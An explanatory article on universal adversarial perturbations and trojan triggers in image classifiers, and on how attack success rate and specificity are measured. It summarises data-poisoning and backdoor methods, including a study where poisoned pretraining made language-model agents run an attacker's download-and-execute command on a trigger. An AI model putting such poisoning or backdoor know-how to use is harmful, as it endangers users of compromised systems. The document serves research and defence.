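# Universal adversarial perturbations as trojan triggers: attack success rate and specificity

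## Adversarial perturbations, universal perturbations and trojans

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed pattern that makes a particular machine-learning model give wrong answers on most inputs it is added to. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone puts into a model by tampering with its training data or weights, and it appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The two can look alike from the outside, since in both cases adding the same small pattern to many different pictures makes the model give wrong answers. But a universal perturbation exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, while a trigger works because someone made the model respond to it.

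Later research used universal perturbations as trojan triggers, mostly in experiments on image classifiers. Evaluating these triggers requires two measures. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs from other classes that a model assigns to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is present. Specificity is, roughly, the extent to which the trigger affects only what the attacker intended.

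### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The computer represents the picture as a row of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one probability per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

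Training sets the network's weights. The trainer feeds in labelled images and computes a loss, a number that rises as the network's probability for the correct class falls. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total loss. Afterwards, the trainer checks accuracy on images held back from training.

The gradients used to adjust a model's weights to lower its loss can also be computed for an image's pixels and used to raise the loss. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way so that the model's answer changes but people hardly notice the difference. The change is usually kept small by requiring the altered image to lie in a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance ε of the original. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the common form, in which an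 attack on an image x succeeds if the model assigns x + r to a wrong class and the change r satisfies ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε. The norm ‖r‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image. For CIFAR-10, ε is customarily 8/255, so every pixel may change, but by no more than about 3% of the range from dark to full brightness. The main alternative is the Euclidean norm ‖r‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest change little. Both norms only approximate what people can see, since two changes of equal size can differ in how noticeable they are.

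An ordinary adversarial perturbation is computed for one image, and each new image requires a new search. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) points out that the attacker therefore needs access to the exact input. A universal perturbation can be computed in advance and applied to images the attacker has never seen, although in the basic setting computing it still requires the model's architecture and weights.

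### One perturbation for most images

The idea comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Let k(x) be the class that the model predicts for an image x, drawn at random from some population of natural images. A perturbation v is universal, on their definition, if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ  and  P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

The number ξ is the maximum size of the perturbation v under the chosen p-norm, and δ is the maximum share of images on which v may fail. With δ = 0.2, v must change the predicted class of at least 80% of images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes. It does not depend on true labels, so an image that the model already misclassifies counts as fooled if its predicted class changes to any other class, including the correct one.

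Their procedure for finding v starts from zero and works through a sample of images, adding the current v to each. If this doesn't change the model's prediction, the procedure computes the smallest further change that carries the image to the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the model switches from one class to another, and adds that change to v. Whenever v grows beyond the limit, the procedure moves it back to the nearest point inside the ball of radius ξ. It makes several passes through the sample, until v fools the required share of the images. The procedure doesn't search for the smallest possible v, and shuffling the images produces a different one. Five perturbations for the same network pointed in almost unrelated directions.

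Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed v on 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection usually divided into 1,000 classes, and tested it on 50,000 others. The perturbation changed no colour value by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. Across six networks, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% (VGG-19) to 93.7% (VGG-F), with ResNet-152 at 84.0%. The rates on unseen images were almost the same as on the images used to compute v. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled the network on more than 30% of unseen images. The perturbations also worked to some extent on networks they were not computed for. The one for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on more than 53% of images, though the rates for some other pairs of networks were just below 40%.

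On the network CaffeNet, a universal perturbation fooled 85% of images, while a random vector of the same Euclidean length fooled 10%, so general fragility to disturbances of that size does not explain the perturbation's success. Both had a length of 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for an average image. The group estimated that random noise would have to be at least ten times as long to fool most images.

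Although the attack had no target class, the network assigned fooled images from many different classes to a handful of "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these labels occupy large regions of image space. A perturbation that sends most inputs to a few classes already has much of the effect of a trigger that sends them all to one.

Attack methods have improved since. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of them on ImageNet under the same limit of 10/255. Over five networks, the average fooling rate was 82.46% for the 2016 procedure and 95.92% for the paper's own method. The new method optimises the pattern against slightly altered versions of the model and the images, so that success depends less on one exact set of weights. The five networks all date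 from 2015 or earlier, so these figures measure progress in the attacks but are weak evidence about current models.

### The geometry behind universality

One perturbation can change the class of many images only if the decision boundaries near those images face in related directions. If the directions were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would do little better than noise. For any image x, the smallest change r(x) that alters its class meets the boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces near x.

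Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gathered these vectors r(x) for many images, scaled each to length one and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of a matrix show how many independent directions its columns mainly span. Here they fell off quickly, whereas those of a matrix of random directions fell off slowly. Most of the boundary's orientations near natural images therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. To test this, they drew a random vector from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions and added it to new images. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

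That still falls well short of 85%. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since the procedure searches for a good direction and the test picked one blindly. But *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) found that the explanation was also incomplete. The paper first proves that if the boundary is flat near each image, and its orientations lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, then there is a perturbation of length proportional to √m such that, for most images, either adding or subtracting it fools the classifier. Random noise needs a length proportional to √d, where d is the dimension of the image space. For a linear classifier, m is one less than the number of classes, so the guarantee is strong. For deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the guarantee becomes too loose to explain perturbations as small as those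 found in practice.

If the decision boundary bends towards an image in the direction of v, a step along v reaches it sooner than it would reach a flat boundary. The second theorem of the 2017 paper covers images that share an m-dimensional subspace of directions in which the boundary bends this way with curvature of at least κ. For such images, a universal perturbation exists whose length is roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, so the more sharply the boundary bends, the smaller the perturbation can be. To check this on a real network, the group used 100 CIFAR-10 images to find the shared curved directions of LeNet, a small classifier, and then drew random vectors from the subspace those directions span. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. The original procedure reached a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 images.

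This account would also explain why an earlier defence failed, since if a whole subspace of directions fools a network, training against a few of them leaves the others effective. In 2016 the group retrained VGG-F with universal perturbations mixed into its training images, then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but it was 80.0% after a second round, and further rounds brought no improvement over the first.

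### Targeted perturbations and patches

A targeted universal perturbation has to make the classifier answer with one particular class, t, rather than just any wrong class. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) define its attack success rate as ρ = P[C(x + v) = t], the probability that the classifier C assigns the perturbed image to t. They find v by lowering the average loss towards t over a sample of images while keeping v inside the norm ball. They add that no natural value of ρ separates universal perturbations from the rest, so universality is a matter of degree. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) uses much the same definition and treats the existence of such a pattern as a systemic vulnerability, since an attacker can exploit it on any input.

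A universal patch can change pixels completely within a small area, whereas a norm ball allows only a slight change to every pixel. People can see the patch, though they may take it for a sticker. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised patches to work across many scenes, positions and viewing conditions, so they could print one and put it in front of a camera. With a "toaster" patch on the table, a classifier labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a similar case with a banana beside the patch. The patch resembles the classic trojan trigger, a sticker, more closely than any faint perturbation does. Unlike a trojan attacker, Brown and colleagues did not influence the classifier's training, so they had to search for a design that would work on it.

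### What the patterns contain, and what remains in dispute

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) offers an alternative to the geometric account. According to the paper, a universal perturbation contains features that the network recognises regardless of the image, and the image behaves like noise relative to the perturbation. A perturbation computed for a single image instead behaves like noise on its own and takes effect only in combination with that image.

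When Park and colleagues magnified targeted universal perturbations, they could make out bird and cat heads and the outlines of cars. The fragments that best resembled the target class also fooled the model most often. The universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted horizontally or vertically, whereas the success rate of perturbations made for single images fell to chance (10% with ten classes) once the shift exceeded eight pixels.

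In their next experiment, they gave each training image a random new label and added a perturbation aimed at that label, so that only the perturbation connected the image to the label. They then trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. With perturbations tailored to each image, the network reached 74.5% accuracy, so those perturbations must carry much information about what the classes look like to a network. With universal perturbations it reached 23.2%, which is not far above chance. Although a universal perturbation looks more like its target class to a person, it contains less of what a network can use to recognise the class in general. It works as a crude, strong signal that overrides the rest of the picture, which is what an attacker would want from a trigger.

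Researchers have not settled on one theory of why adversarial examples exist. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the shared subspace among several explanations, including reliance on predictive but fragile features and the near-linear behaviour of networks. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed another, based on the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends through about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class fill about 10 by the same measure. A set that extends through nearly all dimensions passes close to every point in the space, so every image has a wrong class nearby. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attack better, but even the most robust network's set had about 250 dimensions. The evidence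 across networks is a correlation, backed by a proof for a simplified geometric model. This explanation concerns perturbations of individual images, and the 2017 curvature results explain more directly why a single perturbation works on most images.

Researchers have extended universal perturbations to object detection and to segmentation, the labelling of each pixel. But *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that nobody had yet evaluated them on driving systems built on vision-language models.

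### Trojans

The attacks above change only the input to a clean model, meaning one whose trainer did not tamper with it. A trojan attacker first tampers with the model itself. TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting trojans, lists three requirements for such an attack. The trigger must be rare in normal use so that tests don't set it off. The model should behave normally without the trigger. The attacker should be able to place the trigger at will, or at least know when it will occur.

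*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the field's standard example of a trojan attack. Its threat model, meaning who attacks and with what access, covers two scenarios. In the first, a user who lacks the computing power to train a network sends the design and the training data to an outside trainer, who is the attacker. The attacker may add images to the data, alter the training settings or write the weights by hand, but must return a network of the design the user specified. The user then measures the network's accuracy on private test images and rejects it if the accuracy is below a threshold. In the second scenario, the user downloads a ready-made network and adapts it to a new task. In both, the attacker wants the network to pass the accuracy test and to misbehave when the trigger appears.

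Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits, which a clean network classified with 99.5% accuracy. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was dark in all the original images. They copied some training images, added the pixel, relabelled the copies as the target digit and trained as usual. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of source and target digits. The error on normal images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the images with the trigger did not get the intended wrong label. Some of the network's first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger.

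The second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The tampered networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the clean network. The researchers then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and one of the tampered networks classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. When they retrained another tampered network to read Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, the trigger still reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

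The attacker need not be the trainer. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, distinguish six points of entry:

- the software libraries that developers build on
- outsourced training
- pretrained models offered for download
- data collected from untrusted sources
- training that many participants share
- the weights of a model already in service

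An attacker who can access only the training data has to poison it by inserting altered examples. The victim then trains the model on the poisoned data in the usual way.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered or added. In the digit experiment, a rate of 10% was enough, and raising it made the trigger more reliable but also caused more errors on normal images. Far lower rates can work on large datasets. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) reached an attack success rate of 80.1% by altering 0.16% of the ImageNet training images, and 95.5% by altering 0.39%. Because ImageNet is so large, 0.16% is still 2,000 images.

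Schneider and colleagues use "universal" in their title in a different sense from the one above. A universal perturbation is one pattern that works on most images. A "universal backdoor" is a trojan that lets the attacker make the model classify an image of any class as any target class, in this case any of the 1,000 in ImageNet, by choosing a different trigger for each target. It need not involve a universal perturbation, and the triggers Schneider and colleagues used were grids of black and white squares or blended blocks of colour.

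Gu and colleagues changed the labels of the images they poisoned, so anyone who looked through the data would find stop signs labelled as speed limits. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the image but keeps its correct label, so a person checking the data sees only correctly labelled images. This attack is harder to carry out because a model that can recognise the object from its ordinary features is less likely to rely on the trigger.

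### Two kinds of pattern, two kinds of model

Gu and colleagues distinguished the two fields by calling adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". They also expected trojans to remain possible even if adversarial examples could be prevented, since neural networks are meant to pick out particular features of an input and treat them specially. Gao and colleagues saw the fields as closer, describing the universal patch as a kind of "ghost" trojan that produces a trojan-like effect in a model nobody has tampered with. But they noted that an attacker can choose a trigger freely, whereas a universal perturbation's appearance is determined by the model, and that triggers usually succeed far more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular target class.

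Both differences depend on two independent choices: whether the pattern is arbitrary or optimised, and whether the model is clean or trained to respond to it.

| | Clean model | Model trained to respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrary pattern** | A mere mark: the model usually keeps its answer, apart from some errors where the mark disturbs the picture. | An ordinary trojan, as in the work of Gu and colleagues: the attacker picks any convenient pattern, and training ties it to the wrong answer. |
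| **Optimised pattern** | A universal perturbation or universal patch: the pattern exploits a weakness that honest training left in the model. | An optimised trigger: the attacker searches for a pattern that already acts strongly on the model, then trains the model to respond to it. |

In the traffic-sign experiments, almost all of the yellow square's effect on the trojaned network came from the tampering. The square lowered the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. In the network that Gu and colleagues had trained to misread any sign bearing the square, it lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%.

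That inference is no longer safe when the trigger is optimised. In an early attack described by Gao and colleagues, Liu and co-workers designed the trigger to excite chosen neurons inside an existing network and then needed fewer training examples to tie it to the target class. Such a pattern may fool the model to some degree before anyone tampers with it, so a high attack success rate afterwards does not show how much the tampering added. Measuring that requires testing the same pattern on a clean model. *BackWeak* (2025) evaluates how strongly its triggers, and those from earlier trojan research, act as adversarial perturbations in their own right.

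## What attack success rate measures

The definition of attack success rate translates directly into a formula. Write f for the model, t for the target class and T(x) for the input x with the trigger added, and take M test inputs x₁, …, x_M whose true class is not t. Then

ASR = (number of inputs xᵢ for which f(T(xᵢ)) = t) / M

*Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) gives this formula, and *BITE* (2022), a paper on trojans in text classifiers, gives the same definition in words.

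An input counts as a success whenever the target class gets the highest probability, even if that probability is low. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which compares eight attacks, therefore reports confidence separately, as the average probability of the target class over the successful attempts. On ten ImageNet classes, one attack had an ASR of 100% with an average confidence of only 0.50, while a plain patch trigger of the kind Gu and colleagues used had an ASR of 90.0% with an average confidence of 0.98. These averages imply that if success required a confidence of at least 0.9, the patch would succeed on roughly 70% or more of the inputs and the other attack on at most about 56%. An ASR measured without a confidence threshold is thus hard to compare with one that includes a threshold.

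The fooling rate counts any change in the predicted class. A pattern that made a model call every dog a cat would have a fooling rate of 100% on dogs, but an ASR of zero if the attacker's target was "frog". *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports both measures for triggers that a separate network generates for each image. On a clean model, triggers limited to 25/255 had a fooling rate of 79.5% and an ASR of 45.7%. On the tampered model, the fooling rate was 87.1% and the ASR was 95.5%.

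In the last pair of figures, the ASR is much higher than the fooling rate. An image that moves to the target class has changed class, so it should count towards both rates. The gap is therefore possible only if the test includes images that the model already assigned to the target class. Their class doesn't change, so they don't count as fooled, but they count as successes unless they are excluded from the ASR.

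### Why target-class inputs must be left out

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes, and a model classifies all of them correctly. A trigger that changes none of these predictions has an ASR of 0%, because it moves none of the 9,000 images from other classes into the target class. If the calculation wrongly includes the 1,000 images that already belong to the target class, the same trigger scores 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. A weak trigger that moves 900 images into the target class has an ASR of 900 out of 9,000, or 10%, but including the target-class images raises this to 1,900 out of 10,000, or 19%.

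Counting images that already belong to the target class inflates the attack success rate (ASR). With K equally sized classes, it adds (1 − ASR)/K to the true rate, provided the model still classifies those images as the target class when the trigger is applied. The error is largest for weak triggers and small numbers of classes. With ten classes, a true rate of 95% becomes 95.5%, while a useless trigger scores only 0.1% with 1,000 classes.

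Pang and colleagues define ASR as successful trials divided by total trials, without specifying which inputs count. Their weakest results suggest that they included images already in the target class. Attacks that had clearly failed scored 10.3% and 11.5% on CIFAR-10 and between 11.2% and 12.0% on the ten ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the failed attack scored 1.0%. If this reading is right, a reported 11.4% on ten classes corresponds to a true rate of about 1.6% on images from other classes. The ambiguity matters little for high scores. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) required trojans submitted to one part of their competition to exceed 97% on a test set in which every image carried the trigger. If target-class images were included, the effective threshold was about 96.7%.

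When an attack aims at a single source class, only images from that class count toward its ASR. An average over many pairs of source and target classes can hide large differences. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) first tested a simple version of its attack on all 90 pairs of handwritten digits. The average ASR was 78.7%, but the ASR for threes meant to be classified as ones was 24.7%.

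### The clean-model control

A researcher can find out how much of a trigger's ASR comes from the tampering by training a clean model of the same design and measuring the same pattern's ASR on the same test inputs. If the ASR is 95% on the tampered model and 30% on the clean one, 65 percentage points come from the tampering.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, turned this comparison into a measure, the attack success rate difference:

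ASRD = |ASR(tampered model) − ASR(clean model)|

A signed difference would be better, since the absolute value also gives a positive score to a trigger that works less well after the tampering. Shen and colleagues applied the measure to text classifiers whose triggers were writing styles or sentence structures. To add such a trigger, the attacker rewrites the whole sentence, for instance as poetry or in the style of the Bible. Many of these triggers worked almost as well on clean models as on tampered ones. On a hate-speech dataset, poetic rewriting had an ASR of 88.6% on a clean version of BERT, a widely used language model, and 90.0% on the tampered version, so the trojan contributed about 1.5 points.

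They found two reasons for this. Rewriting can produce sentences unlike anything in the training data. A statistical test flagged 21.1% of the sentences in poetic versions of film reviews as such. Rewriting can also change a sentence's meaning so that the target class becomes the correct answer, and the attack then counts as a success even though the model made no mistake.

In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the control on images. They trained two clean networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, used one to compute optimised triggers and tested them on the other. These triggers are computed separately for each image, so they are not universal perturbations, but the control works the same way. The table shows their results beside those of Shen and colleagues and Luo and colleagues.

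| Trigger | Data | ASR, clean model | ASR, tampered model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (Huang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 99.9% | 99.4 |
| Perturbation optimised for each image (Huang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 74.8% | 99.9% | 25.1 |
| Perturbation generated for each image (Luo and colleagues) | Ten ImageNet classes | 45.7% | 95.5% | 49.8 |
| Inserted words (Shen and colleagues) | Film reviews | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
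| Sentence structure (Shen and colleagues) | Film reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Biblical style (Shen and colleagues) | Film reviews | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |

The arbitrary patch passes easily because its 0.5% success rate is ordinary error. Clean networks of this type classify about 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. If their errors were spread evenly over the classes, they would assign about 0.6% of images from other classes to the target class without any trigger. The inserted words start from a higher success rate because the film reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, so every mistake on a review from the non-target class counts as a success.

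The difference alone can understate how well an attack works when the clean model's rate is already high. Tampering raised the success rate of Huang and colleagues' optimised perturbation by only 25.1 points, but this took it from 74.8% to 99.9%, which gives the attacker a nearly perfect trigger. Reporting both rates shows how well the attack works and how much of that is due to the trojan.

The result also depends on which network produced the trigger. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues used four networks to compute perturbations for the same clean classifier. The ASR ranged from 40.9% to 75.5% and was highest when the network had the same design as the classifier. A low ASR on one clean model is therefore weak evidence that an optimised trigger would have little effect on another.

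Papers on trojans do not consistently report the control. Huang and colleagues put it in an appendix, and Luo and colleagues put it in their main results. Lederer and colleagues use a universal perturbation as the trigger, which makes the control especially important, but they show the result for clean models only as dotted lines in a graph. Their tables comparing attacks list rates only for tampered models. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, give the accuracy of clean and tampered models on clean images (92.7% and 92.1% on traffic signs) and the ASR of tampered models on images with the trigger (just under 100%). Their comparison omits the ASR of clean models on images with the trigger. Their triggers were small patches of random colours, so the omission probably matters little.

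### How the rate varies with the kind of trigger

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists the success rates of 16 trojans in one ImageNet classifier, which lets readers compare trigger types within a single network. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, had inserted the trojans to test whether interpretability tools, which help people see what a network responds to, could reveal the triggers. They published 12 of the trojans and kept four secret for the competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

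| Kind of trigger | How it appears in the image | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted onto the image | Smiley 95.8%, clownfish 93.3%, green star* 98.0%, strawberry* 92.0% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn with a certain texture | Jaguar 98.1%, elephant skin 100%, jellybeans* 96.0%, wood grain* 82.0% |
| Natural feature | An object that is already in the scene | Fork 30.8%, apple 38.7%, sandwich 37.2%, donut 42.8%, spoon 24.2%, carrot 32.2%, chair 17.6%, potted plant 40.0% |

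*Works only on images of one source class.

The natural features did far worse than the other two types, although each had about twice as many poisoned training images as a patch or a style. This is probably because they vary more. A patch looks much the same each time apart from added noise and colour changes, but chairs differ in shape and size, may be half hidden, and appear alongside other objects that suggest the correct class. The researchers made these trojans only by relabelling photographs in which a detector had found the object, so they could not control how prominent it was.

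Small differences within the table mean little. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and the four triggers restricted to one source class all have rates that are multiples of 2%, which suggests each was tested on 50 images. If so, the wood-grain trigger worked on 41 of 50 images, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

The table gives no rates for a clean network, but a clean network with 1,000 classes would hardly ever label a photograph containing a chair as a coho salmon, the target class. Nearly all of the 17.6% ASR must therefore come from the trojan. The poetic style's ASR was five times as high, but almost none of it came from the trojan.

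### Models that generate text

A model that writes text or issues commands has no fixed list of classes, so researchers have to decide which outputs count as a success. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on partly poisoned web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They counted an attempt as successful if the output contained a particular command that would download and run a script from the attacker's server. Matching text this way can count commands that would not work, so they had another language model check the matches. It classified 98.5% of the matches for one type of trigger and 93.7% for the other as working commands.

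Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Hu and colleagues therefore ran each prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one output, a measure called Pass@32. For their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the rate was 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary string that could occur naturally in a user's request, and 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to insert. With the ordinary trigger, the rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion.

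Pass@32 is not comparable with an image classifier's ASR, which is based on one attempt per input. If a prompt has a 2% chance of producing the command on each run, it has a 48% chance of doing so at least once in 32 independent runs. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure suits agents because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Judging how reliable the trojan is still requires the single-attempt rate, which they also report.

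In the controls, clean models never produced the command, with or without the trigger. Tampered models produced it in 0.0% of outputs on a standard set of command-line tasks, and in at most 0.06% of outputs on the test prompts with the trigger removed. The 0.06% is a share of individual outputs. Over 32 runs per prompt, at most 1.9% of prompts could have produced the command at least once, and this is the figure to compare with 10.5%.

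### When a low rate is enough

Researchers usually treat a trojan as successful only if its ASR is very high. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls an attack "effective" above 90% and "highly effective" above 95%, provided that accuracy on clean inputs hardly falls. Harikumar and colleagues required 99%. These thresholds are conventions, and *Live Trojan Attacks* notes that attackers will set their own.

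The success rate an attacker needs depends mainly on how many attempts they get. Someone who wants a particular car to misread a particular sign may get only one, and a 20% rate is then poor. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 17.6%, the rate of the chair trigger, ten attempts give an 86% chance. This estimate is too high for image classifiers, because they normally give the same answer for the same image. The attacker would need ten different images, and similar images may all fail together. The calculation fits better when a trigger reaches many users of a text generator, though failed attempts give defenders more chances to notice the trigger.

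An attacker who accepts a low ASR can poison less of the data. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the ASR on a hate-speech dataset rose from about 0 to 0.6 as the poisoned share of the training data rose from 0.5% to 10%. Accuracy on clean text stayed near 90%, so measuring it would not have revealed even the heaviest poisoning. The main drawback of poisoning more was that someone inspecting the data was more likely to notice.

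A weaker trojan might also leave fainter traces in the finished model. Researchers in the TrojAI programme tested whether detectors built for trojans with a high ASR still recognised those with a low one. NIST, the US standards institute, had trained the models for the programme's competitions and left out tampered models whose triggers worked too poorly. The researchers ran the competitors' existing detectors on these rejected models and on the clean models from the original tests. They scored each detector by its ROC-AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

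The first set came from a 2023 competition on models that answer questions about a text. The stand-in for ASR was an F1 score from 0 to 1, which measures how closely the model's answers match the ones the attacker wants. The competition had required a score above 0.75. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The detectors' ROC-AUC fell only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05. It did not fall noticeably more for the detectors that had done best on the original models, which suggests that they had not simply specialised in strong trojans.

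The second set came from a 2024 competition on large language models, which required an ASR above 95% for every trigger in a model. Twelve rejected models performed well enough on clean inputs but fell below 95% on all their triggers. The researchers tested each team's best detector on these twelve. The top four detectors had perfectly separated trojaned from clean models in the competition, but their results on the twelve varied widely, and the worst of them did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few to estimate how often detectors would fail like this, and the two competitions differed in too many ways to attribute the result to model size. No one designed these trojans to be weak, so they may not resemble those of an attacker who deliberately chose a low ASR.

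## Three meanings of specificity

Researchers use the word "specificity" for three different properties of a trojan attack. Specificity on clean inputs means the tampering hardly changes the model's answers to inputs without the trigger. Specificity to the trigger means no other pattern activates the trojan. Specificity to the source class means the trigger works only on inputs of the class the attacker chose. A trojan can score well on one of these and badly on another, so calling an attack "highly specific" tells a reader little unless the test inputs are also described. TrojAI's *Introduction* uses the word more loosely, to distinguish trojans from data poisoning that simply makes a model useless.

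### Specificity on clean inputs

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, treat adversarial inputs and tampered models as two routes to the same wrong answer. Changing the input costs fidelity, while changing the model costs specificity, because it may affect inputs the attacker did not mean to touch. Write f₀ for the original model, f₁ for the tampered model and R for a reference set of inputs that the attacker is not targeting. The specificity loss is the share of reference inputs on which the two models disagree:

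specificity loss = (number of x in R for which f₁(x) ≠ f₀(x)) / |R|

Specificity on clean inputs is then one minus this loss. The paper's formula has the original model on both sides of the inequality, so it would always give zero. This is a misprint, since an earlier definition in the paper compares the tampered model's predictions with the original's.

Pang and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images and used the remaining test images as the reference set. When the attacker changed only the model and needed at least 90% confidence in the wrong answer, the average loss ranged from 0.12% on CIFAR-10 to 3.83% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. However, the table labels these figures as drops in accuracy, which are not the same as disagreements.

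Suppose tampering lowers a model's accuracy on 10,000 images from 95.0% to 94.8%. The tampered model may have lost 20 correct answers and kept all its other answers, so it disagrees with the original on 0.2% of the images. But it may instead have lost 520 correct answers and gained 500 on images that the original got wrong. Its accuracy would still be 94.8%, but the models would disagree on 10.2% of the images. A fall in accuracy therefore gives only a lower limit on the specificity loss.

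Counting disagreements requires the original model. If the attacker trained the tampered model from scratch, there is no original, so a separately trained clean model has to be used instead. Two clean models trained from different random starting weights also disagree on some images, so tampering would not account for all of the measured loss. Accuracy is easier to compare in that case, which may be one reason papers on trojans usually report it instead.

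### Specificity to the trigger

Neither disagreements nor accuracy on clean images can show whether other patterns activate the trojan, because clean images don't contain those patterns. A separate test is needed. Take M test inputs x₁, …, x_M from outside the target class t, and K patterns other than the intended trigger. Write pⱼ(xᵢ) for the input xᵢ with pattern j added. Then

false activation rate = (number of pairs i, j for which f₁(pⱼ(xᵢ)) = t) / (K × M)

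specificity to the trigger = 1 − false activation rate

The false activation rate is simply the average ASR of the wrong patterns.

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, showed that this measure can differ widely from clean accuracy. They tampered with a CIFAR-10 classifier 51 times, each time using a different black-and-white trigger of 3 × 3 pixels. The triggers had an average ASR of 98.7%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. They then used trigger inversion to search the finished models for small patterns that sent many images to one class. They found a continuous range of effective patterns, many of which worked better than the original trigger. A model trained on a checkerboard trigger also responded to the same checkerboard with black and white swapped, and to some patterns in between.

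Patterns the search produced for the true target class had an average ASR above 94.3%, while those for the other nine classes stayed below 5.8%. The tampering, rather than general fragility, caused this difference. During training, the models learned to respond to a broader family of patterns than the attacker had shown them.

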